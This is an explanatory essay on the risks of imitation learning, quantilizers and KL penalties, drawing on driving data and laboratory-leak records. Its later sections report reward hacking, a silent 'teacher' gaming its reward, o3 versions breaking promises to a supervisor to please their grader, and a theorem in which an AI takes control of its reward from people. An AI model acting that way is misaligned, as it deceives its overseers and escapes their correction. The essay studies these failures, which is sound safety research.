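Even a bound that holds for every action doesn't limit how many actions are taken. If a task ends in disaster once in a million times, a worker who performs it 12,500 times a year (50 times a day for 250 days) causes one disaster in 80 years on average, so most such workers retire without causing one. A fleet of AI systems that performs the task a million times a day, exactly as people do, causes one disaster a day on average. With *q* = 0.01, the bound allows up to 100 a day on average.

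The fleet reaches that limit only if the danger comes from something people rarely do. For example, people might take a shortcut in 1 job out of 100. If the shortcut ends in disaster 1 time in 10,000 and the normal method is always safe, they cause one disaster per million jobs. If the proxy reward favors the shortcut, the quantilizer takes it in every job, and the fleet causes 100 disasters a day.

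If people take the dangerous step in half of their jobs, an AI can at most double its frequency, however it chooses its actions. If everyone takes it every time, a quantilizer is as dangerous as an imitator. Optimization therefore adds the most risk when the dangerous act is an uncommon shortcut. When the act is truly ordinary, nearly all the risk comes from imitation.

Defenders of imitation can correctly reply that the fleet is no riskier per action than people are, provided the copy is accurate and the AI works in the same surroundings. It would take 29,200 such workers to perform a million actions a day, and together they would also cause about one disaster a day. If those workers were already doing the job, replacing them with the fleet adds no disasters. And if the benefit of an average action outweighs its expected harm, that is still true when the fleet takes a million actions a day.

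The defense is much weaker when the AI does work that nobody did before, and cheap labor tends to create such work. Ten workers perform the task 125,000 times a year and cause a disaster every eight years on average. They have about a 29% chance of getting through a decade without one. The fleet does a decade of their work in 30 hours. Society may have tolerated the task because disasters were far enough apart to repair the damage and pay for it before the next one. The value of each action may also fall, since the thousandth disaster can do more harm than the first if it hits people who are still recovering from earlier ones.

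How quickly the task is repeated also matters. If investigators need a week to find out what went wrong, the ten workers will perform the task about 2,400 more times that week, with about a 1 in 400 chance of a second disaster. The fleet will perform it seven million times and cause seven more disasters on average.

One advantage of a fleet is that its operators can stop every copy at once and correct them all with one update, while retraining thousands of people takes months. This helps more the sooner someone notices the first disaster. A network outage is obvious within minutes, but an infection picked up in a laboratory may take days to produce symptoms. Identical copies may also run into the same hidden fault together, so that an average of one disaster a day means 100 days with none, followed by 100 at once. The operators would then see no disasters until it was too late to prevent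 them by stopping the fleet.

The fleet would have to be 2,920 times safer per action than the ten workers to cause no more disasters than they do. Imitation is meant only to match the human rate, and the quantilizer's guarantee allows a higher one, so an improvement of that size would have to come from another safeguard.

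## What does a learner miss when its examples contain no disasters?

An imitator matches the human rate of disasters only if it copies people accurately, and it is likely to copy them least accurately in the situations where disasters happen. Competent people seldom get into trouble, so a record of their work contains few examples of trouble or of how they got out of it. The record also leaves out most of what they were worried about.

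### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an AI learns network maintenance from a record of 30,000 jobs, none of which ended in an outage. If each job causes an outage with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *n* jobs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

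If a task is done *n* times without an outage, the statistical rule of three rules out, at 95% confidence, only outage rates above about 3/*n*. For 30,000 jobs, that limit is 1 in 10,000, so a fleet that performs the task a million times a day could still cause nearly 100 outages a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million jobs without an outage.

Even this is optimistic, because real jobs are not independent. In the earlier example, a command causes an outage once in 10,000 uses on average, but only on the one day in 1,000 when a safeguard is out of order. If the jobs were independent, 30,000 of them would pass without an outage only about 5% of the time. But if the engineers did all 30,000 within 100 days, there is about a 90% chance that the safeguard worked on all of those days and no outage occurred. For this hazard, the developers have only 100 observations,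 so the rule of three lets them exclude only a safeguard that fails on more than 3% of days.

A pure imitator copies actions without estimating any of these rates. It lacks examples of people responding to danger. If engineers abandon a job once in 50,000 times because something looks wrong, a record of 30,000 jobs has about a 55% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, an AI that meets the same warning sign has to extrapolate from jobs in which everything was fine, and learned models can be unreliable in situations missing from their training data.

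### How small errors build up

Developers usually measure an imitator's error rate on situations taken from the human record. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell, two roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that this rate can badly understate how many mistakes the imitator will make when it works alone.

Say that a job takes *T* steps, and that in any situation an expert would have reached, the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would make *T*ε of them per job on average. But one mistake can take it somewhere no expert ever went. It has no examples to follow there, so it may get every remaining step wrong as well. There are *T* chances to make a first mistake and at most *T* wrong steps once that happens, so the average can be as high as

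*T* × ε × *T* = *T*²ε

If ε is 1 in 10,000, a 100-step job would have 0.01 mistakes on average if the mistakes stayed separate, and up to 1 if they compounded. For a 1,000-step job, the averages would be 0.1 and up to 100.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also gives the result in terms of cost. The imitator's extra cost per job is at most *T*²ε times the maximum cost of a single step. This limit is useful when no single step can do much harm. If one wrong command can cause a billion-dollar outage, the limit for the 100-step job is $1 billion per job, which is too high to be reassuring.

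Their remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to collect corrections. The imitator does the task itself, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to.

In one test, a simple program learned to steer from screen images in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Giving it more laps by a human expert did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't include recoveries from mistakes. When the expert also corrected the program's own driving, it almost never fell after five rounds of corrections and never fell after fifteen. In a second test, a program learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a near-optimal planning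 algorithm. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its examples didn't show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it, and the program often got stuck there. Corrections from the planner largely solved this problem too.

DAgger's guarantee limits the learner's extra loss to roughly *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to *T*, the length of the job. If the mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the loss can again grow with the square of *T*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert questions as it learns. Because disasters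 usually can't be undone, corrections work less well for them than for reversible mistakes.

Collecting corrections also means letting the imitator make mistakes. The game put the kart back on the track after every fall, but a company could not let an AI learn by taking down the company's backbone network. The company would need a realistic simulator, or an engineer who steps in before the command runs.

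Adding a safeguard only after training can cause a similar problem. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) studied a safety layer that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. They found that imitation error grows in proportion to the task's length if the layer is present during training, but up to quadratically if it is added afterward.

### Copying care without the reason for it

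An engineer may check a command twice out of habit or because a mistake would take down the network, and the log looks the same in both cases. A pure imitator will also check twice, whatever the reason. But once the developers add a proxy reward for speed, the second check looks like wasted time, because the log doesn't show why the engineer made it.

A learner can try to recover the reason through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from people's behavior to the rewards and penalties that would explain it. But many different penalties can explain the same behavior. People walk around both a puddle and an open manhole, so a learner that sees only their routes can infer that they want to avoid both, but not that the manhole is far worse.

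Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that people reveal which situations are dangerous by how careful they are. Young animals learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without seeing an attack. The paper tests the idea in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. The board is four squares by six, with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of that edge. A move sometimes goes in a random direction, and the player can make this less likely by being more careful, which reduces its reward. At carefulness level *c*, the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and each extra level reduces the reward by the same amount.

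A simplified version, in which each level takes away one point and every slip ends in a fall, shows why this is so informative. Going from level *c* − 1 to level *c* lowers the chance of a fall by 2⁻ᶜ, so it is worthwhile only if a fall takes away at least 2ᶜ points. Two players may take exactly the same path across the board but stop at different levels. If one stops at level 3 and the other at level 10, the first must think a fall takes away between 8 and 16 points, and the second between 1,024 and 2,048.

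Hanslope and Aitchison first tested a standard method, which ignores carefulness, on 10,000 computer-generated runs. It located the cliff and the goal but massively underestimated the penalty for falling. When they included carefulness, 100 computer-generated runs were enough to reveal how severe the penalty was. Ten runs by a human, who held a key down longer to move more carefully, were also enough, although the estimates from these runs varied considerably.

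This test is very small, with a board of 24 squares and only one human player, one of the researchers, who knew the game well. The comparison is also uneven, because the standard method used a version of the game in which moves always went as intended. The player also stated a level of care for every move, which people don't normally do at work. The researchers suggest using the speed of people's actions instead. For the network AI, that might mean recording how long an engineer paused before a command, or whether they called a colleague first.

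However, people's carefulness can reveal only the dangers they know about. When an ordinary action causes a catastrophe only rarely, their calm may mislead a learner as much as their lack of past accidents. Facebook's engineers had no reason to take special care with a routine command that their audit tool was supposed to check. NASA's engineers became less worried about foam as the harmless flights added up, so a learner watching them would have concluded that foam was a minor problem.

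### Evidence from driving

Driving is the best-studied practical case. Companies have recorded a great deal of it, and crashes are common enough to count. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the robotaxi company Waymo, trained simulated cars on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco.

They divided the driving into 10-second segments and used a separate model to predict which were most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. Then they combined imitation with a simple reward that penalized the car for coming within about a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The car had to learn everything else through imitation, such as keeping a natural speed and obeying traffic rules.

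The table gives the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road. All four methods trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which gave the best results overall.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings only | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
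| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the system that combined imitation with a reward failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitators. On the full test set, it did no better than that imitator and covered less distance. The reward thus helped in dangerous situations that were rare in the human examples. In one of them, the imitator hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined system left enough room.

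An important weakness of the simulation was that the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react if the car did something new. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined system, 15 were collisions in which one of these replayed road users ran into it, compared with 6 of 40 for the imitator. Some of these collisions might not have happened on a real street. The failures were also far more frequent than serious crashes are in real traffic, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-in-a-million events. Finally, the researchers knew what to penalize, whereas nobody at Facebook could have written a penalty for a bug they didn't know about.

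By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion with less data. Crash counts for human drivers and driverless cars are hard to compare because people leave around half of all crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies had to report even trivial scrapes until 2025 (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) therefore read the companies' crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about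 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The judgments were subjective, and the total was only 64 crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which explains part of the drop in injuries.

A perfect copy of the average driver would crash as often as the average driver, so imitation of typical driving cannot explain these results. Part of the improvement may come from imitating better drivers than average, since the human figures include people who were drunk or distracted, and a company can leave such driving out of its training data. The rest has to come from something added to imitation. Waymo's researchers were adding rewards by 2022, and the company also credits remote staff who help the cars in unusual situations. Analysts have also pointed out, according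 to Quartz (2026), that the cars are limited to urban roads mapped in advance. The crash figures show that a machine doing an ordinary human task can have far fewer serious accidents than people do, but they cover the service as a whole, so they cannot be used to work out how much each of these factors contributed.

A lower crash rate does not always mean fewer crashes. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile fell. Most were minor. If the new trips replaced trips by human drivers, the city may still have had fewer crashes overall.

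The evidence is weakest for deaths, the rarest and worst outcomes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, that excludes only rates above about 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had about 2.2, so the cars could have been more than twice as deadly as human drivers and still had no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo has now driven more than five times as many miles and says that is still too few to compare deaths with any confidence.

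## Does a penalty for departing from human-like behavior hold under strong optimization?

Waymo's researchers improved on plain imitation by adding a reward, and companies train language models in much the same way, first to imitate human text and then to maximize a reward. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from the behavior it learned by imitation, is meant to keep the second step from undoing the safety of the first. It works best when the optimization is mild and the reward's errors are small, and it is more likely to fail when a capable system finds the reward's largest errors.

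### What the penalty charges for

To calculate the KL divergence of a new policy π from a base policy π₀, take the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become, then average over the actions the new policy takes:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose engineers check spare capacity before 90% of jobs and skip the check before 10%, while a trained AI skips it half the time. The divergence is

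0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

If the engineers skipped the check only once in a million jobs, the same AI's divergence from them would be 6.2 nats. If they never skipped it, the divergence would be infinite, and no finite reward could offset the penalty.

Simpler measures lack this property. Total variation distance, for example, depends only on how much probability moves, so raising an action's probability from 0% to 1% is penalized the same as raising it from 10% to 11%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit of this kind, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the proxy reward, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

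Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the standard formula for the policy that best trades reward against the penalty:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

If rewards run from 0 to 1, no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy, a limit similar to the quantilizer's 1/*q*. The table shows what happens to an action that the base policy takes once in a million choices, if that action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.

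| Penalty strength β | Largest possible increase | How often the system takes the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 1.5 times in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% of the time |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% of the time |

A strong penalty keeps a rare action rare. But this protection disappears quickly as the penalty weight β falls, and a developer who tunes β for test scores may not notice the loss.

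Some training methods cap the total divergence instead of penalizing it, and a cap can still allow a large increase in the risk of disaster. Say a command always causes a billion-dollar outage, and engineers issue it by mistake once in a million jobs, at an average cost of $1,000 per job. An AI that issues it 100 times as often, once in 10,000 jobs, raises the average cost to $100,000. Its divergence from the engineers is only about 0.0004 nats, because KL divergence is an average and the AI rarely acts differently from them. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could make the command at most 10 times as common.

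Neither a penalty nor a budget reduces the harm that the base policy already does. The formula multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If engineers use a hazardous method for one in ten of the jobs they finish, and the reward depends only on whether the job is finished, the AI will also use that method for one in ten of the jobs it finishes, whatever the value of β.

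Li and colleagues tested the effect on a language model with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The program that checked its answers was designed to accept some wrong ones as well as the right one. At the start, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty cut this share to about 3%, because the model learned from the other problems to avoid that answer. A penalty with β = 0.3 kept the share where it had started, and accuracy after training was 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty. But when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, training without a penalty, using one common method, raised the share by 66 percentage points. In this experiment, holding the model to its starting mix of right and wrong answers helped only when training would otherwise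 have made the mix worse. Because the model was so small, the result demonstrates a mechanism but does not predict what a large model would do.

### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

The limit of e^(1/β) applies only if the reward has a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards without one. It treats the proxy reward as an answer's true usefulness plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

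With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn as much proxy reward as you like while staying as close as you like to the base policy. It does this by copying the base policy almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer that the reward enormously overrates. Suppose that for the base policy, the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², starting from *x* = 1. Each policy in this table adds about 200 to the average proxy reward:

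| Size of error the policy seeks | How often the base policy makes it | How often the new policy makes it | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.13 |
| Over 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 |
| Over 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

A policy incurs a smaller penalty for the same gain in average reward when the gain comes from a rarer and more overrated answer. The last policy's average reward is about 100 times higher than the base policy's, but it is no more useful because it behaves like the base policy in all but one answer in a million.

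If the errors had a light tail, with the chance of an error above *x* equal to e^(−*x*), raising the average error by 200 would take a divergence of at least 195 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true usefulness, in the sense that the best policy becomes more and more useful as developers relax the penalty. If usefulness has no upper limit, neither does this improvement.

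Light-tailed errors can still cause failure if they depend on how useful an answer is. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think real errors depend on usefulness. They offer this as the reason that OpenAI researchers saw true performance fall under heavy optimization in 2023, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

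Their evidence on that point comes from two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The researchers used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and also used the medium-sized model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result for the medium-sized model on random text. The researchers then searched for text that the medium-sized model would badly overrate. The best example they found was so unlikely to come from the chat model that using it 1% of the time would increase the divergence from the chat model by more than 13 nats but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

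That is reassuring about two reward models from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together.

Much of the newer training avoids the problem because a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leaves no room for huge errors in the reward. But capping a reward can create another problem. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks for profit, where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If its developers cap the reward to remove the heavy tail, the AI has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

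### When the base policy is only a prediction of people

Like a quantilizer, a KL penalty normally relies on a learned model of people, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI can be close to the model without being close to the people. Suppose again that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a command that engineers never issue. Imitation training is designed to make KL(people ‖ model) small, and here it is only 0.001 nats. An AI that acts exactly as the model predicts incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the engineers, KL(AI ‖ people), is infinite because it sometimes issues a command that they never issue.

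Their main theorem describes how a capable AI could use this gap. It concerns an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of how the demonstrators behave. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrators well. Write a variant that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts whatever actions earn nearly the most reward.
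2. The variant is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If this takes 20 bits (an invented figure), the variant starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.
4. Every program has such a variant. When the event finally happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing course of action a probability of at least about one in a million.
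5. An AI that switches to this course pays at most about 14 nats, the logarithm of a million. It pays mainly at the start, because the imitator soon comes to expect more of the same.

The 14 nats cover everything the AI does from then on, however long it runs. This amount also doesn't depend on how careful the demonstrators were. If the only way to get nearly the maximum reward is to do something terrible, such as taking control of the reward away from people, a penalty that allows 14 nats of divergence does not rule that out.

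More training data would help very little. It makes unprecedented events more complicated to describe, since the simple ones have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions absent from the data. For the network AI, an unprecedented event could be as mundane as the first job on a new model of router.

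### The teacher who said nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, which also wrote the student's lines. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies were, and that rating was the reward.

The researchers first tried the usual penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word), but could not find a good setting. Once the AI found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the AI from learning at all. They switched to a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

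With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The AI used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The AI also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not stay silent as reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget trying.

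GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the base model's to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7% of cases. When the teacher had more room to optimize, at 20 nats, the share rose to 88.7%.

A teacher who always kept silent could be within 10 nats of real conversations only if the teacher stayed silent throughout at least 1 real conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. They conclude that the 10-nat AI was probably further from people than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

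The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that would need unlimited computing power, whereas the experiment used Mixtral and produced a harmless failure. The theory also predicts that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward will be simple because they are optimal. The experiment did not test this prediction, since silence is simple for other reasons. It did show that a small budget can be enough for a lasting change in behavior if the change is simple and the model readily continues it. Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody has yet found a practical way to build it.

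### How far training moves models

They also found that the total divergence matters more than the divergence per token. When conversations were longer but the limit on total divergence was the same, the AI had fewer nats available per token, yet empty replies were at least as frequent. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A small divergence per token can therefore add up to a large total.

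For example, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took models trained for safety and trained them further on school mathematics. Most ended up within 0.3 nats per token of where they had started. At that limit, a 100-token response adds up to 30 nats, more than the silent teacher needed for a whole conversation. Scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew, which supports the idea behind the penalty, though the correlation alone does not prove that the divergence caused the loss.

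*Rebellious Student* (2026) found that a standard form of reinforcement learning left a model's predictions close to the base model's at most positions in a response, even on hard mathematics problems. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the divergence was largest at the very beginning of the response and then dropped sharply. Training had mostly made the model more likely to open with certain words. For one 14-billion-parameter model, giving the base model such an opening produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. The silent teacher also diverged mainly at the start, but here the change made the model better, and a KL penalty does not distinguish between the two cases.

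*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. In tests on a one-billion-parameter model, stronger penalties kept the model closer to its base but reduced exploration. A method that instead blocked updates where the reward model was unreliable reached higher peak true performance. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also got better results by steering training toward regions where the reward is more accurate.

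In one direct test, the penalty did little to reduce reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting errors in the scoring). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from one AI judge, four with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and one with no penalty. A stronger judge then graded the results, and all five versions showed similar reward hacking. A heavier penalty might have prevented it, but a heavy enough penalty would also have stopped the model from learning anything useful.

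Programming details can weaken the penalty further. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that even a correct estimate of the divergence can push the model in the wrong direction, depending on how the training program uses it. Some common setups made training unstable or contributed to its collapse. So a developer who reports using a KL penalty may not be applying the penalty the theory describes.

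### Learning to please the grader

The theorem's most worrying case is an AI that pursues reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The study calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its work.

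A model whose goal is to please its grader will behave like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each saved version. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task above all else and company leaders who insist on honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

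| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about its grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also planted beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

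The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports some weaker results. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small and the evidence mixed. The method also gave the wrong result for one of three models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. That model was supposed to favor users, but on three of the four sets it appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than to the measurement.

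A toy model in *Physics of RL*, a forum post, suggests how such a tendency could spread even if it starts out very rare. In the model, reward-seeking works in every training task, while a trick specific to one task doesn't help in others, so reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports, from a small simulation, that a trait can spread without earning reward if it tends to accompany behavior that does. A trait that never appears cannot spread. For the network AI, a habit of skipping checks could spread this way if the engineers who finish the most jobs also skip the most checks.

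A penalty ought to slow these mechanisms, because they work by making rare behavior common. But Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run, not runs with and without a penalty, so their results cannot show whether a penalty would have kept o3 from learning to please its grader.

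## How do routine laboratory actions cause outbreaks?

A routine mistake in a biology laboratory can go unnoticed for months, unlike one that causes a network outage. A vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, leaked bacteria in the summer of 2019, and the first cluster of infections was discovered in November.

### The Lanzhou leak

The factory made an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock or unpasteurized dairy products. Brucellosis rarely kills, but it can cause disabling complications and sometimes returns years later. *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019* (Lina, Kunasekaran and Moa, 2021) reports that the factory cleaned with an expired disinfectant, which failed to kill all the bacteria. The surviving bacteria left the factory in its exhaust, and the wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and nearby neighborhoods.

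By December, 181 people connected with the institute had tested positive for antibodies. Health officials then widened the testing to local residents and people who had worked in the area. By November 30, 2020, they had confirmed 10,528 infections among 68,571 people tested, or about 15%. The authorities stopped production and revoked the factory's license to make the vaccine.

The leak may not account for all of these infections, because brucellosis was already present in the province and antibody tests can detect past infections. But the whole province had recorded only about 1,500 cases a year, so earlier infections are unlikely to explain most of the total.

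A worker goes through the same motions whether or not the disinfectant works, so an AI that copied those motions perfectly would have caused the same leak. The expired disinfectant was easier to discover than the bug in Facebook's audit tool, since someone could have checked the expiry date.

The expired stock was also a shared cause of failure, because it weakened every cleaning until somebody replaced it. Lina and colleagues add that the plant had a leak at the same time, which suggests that a second barrier had also failed.

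### Pirbright and other escapes

In August 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle and pigs escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England and contaminated nearby farms. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) cite the official investigators' 2007 report and trace the escape to contaminated wastewater from old, damaged drainage pipes.

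Sending wastewater down a drain is routine laboratory work, and the person doing it cannot see whether a pipe has cracked further along. Preventing the outbreak required someone to inspect and repair the pipes. Better training for the person using the drain would not have helped, and neither would an AI that imitated that person more accurately.

False assumptions also led to two incidents in the United States. In 2015, US military laboratories shipped live anthrax because a process meant to kill it had not fully worked. In 2014, staff moving laboratories at the National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. Blacksell and colleagues attribute that lapse to weak inventories and to earlier staff not passing on what they knew. They record no infections from either incident.

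### What the reviews count

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports for laboratory accidents between 2000 and 2021. They found 94 reports describing 309 infections acquired in laboratories, eight of them fatal. They also found 16 accidental escapes, in which a pathogen got past the equipment or building meant to contain it. They count Lanzhou as an escape, so its 10,528 infections are not among the 309.

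The escapes vary enormously in size:

| Human infections recorded | Number of escapes |
|---|---|
| 10,528 (Lanzhou, 2019) | 1 |
| 11 (SARS, Beijing, 2004) | 1 |
| 8 or 10 (polio, India, 2000–2003) | 1 |
| 1 (SARS, Singapore and Taiwan, 2003) | 2 |
| None | 6 |
| Animals only, or number not stated | 5 |

If the escapes in the last row infected nobody, the average is about 660 infections per escape, or about 1.5 without Lanzhou. Someone who had studied only the other 15 escapes would have had little reason to expect one that infected thousands of people.

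Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3% of the 309 laboratory infections to procedural errors. This category covers any identified or suspected breach of safety procedures, including poor training and the wrong choice of protective equipment, so a procedural error doesn't always mean that a worker broke a rule they knew.

*Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, also accounts for about 70% of the infections that the review attributes to procedural errors. It caused 154 of the 309 infections, 150 of them through procedural errors. Among the other 155 infections, procedural errors account for only about 41%. Much of the *Salmonella* total comes from a single outbreak, which infected 109 people in 38 US states. Most were students in teaching laboratories or employees of clinical ones, but some were children who lived with them.

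The figure for spills has the same weakness. Spills caused 7.1% of the infections, or about 22, and 21 of those involved another type of *Salmonella*. Because the totals come from so few incidents, the percentages depend heavily on which outbreaks someone investigated and published.

Of the infections, 81% involved pathogens in the second of four risk groups, which are less dangerous than those in the third and fourth. Blacksell and colleagues suggest this may be because people see less risk in working with them, or because far more people work with them, in hospitals and classrooms as well as research laboratories. In contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved pathogens in the third group.

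A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found many more infections. It analyzed 250 reports describing 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. In both settings, major risk factors included needlestick injuries and ineffective protective equipment or containment. Research laboratories often reported inadequate decontamination, the same kind of failure as in Lanzhou.

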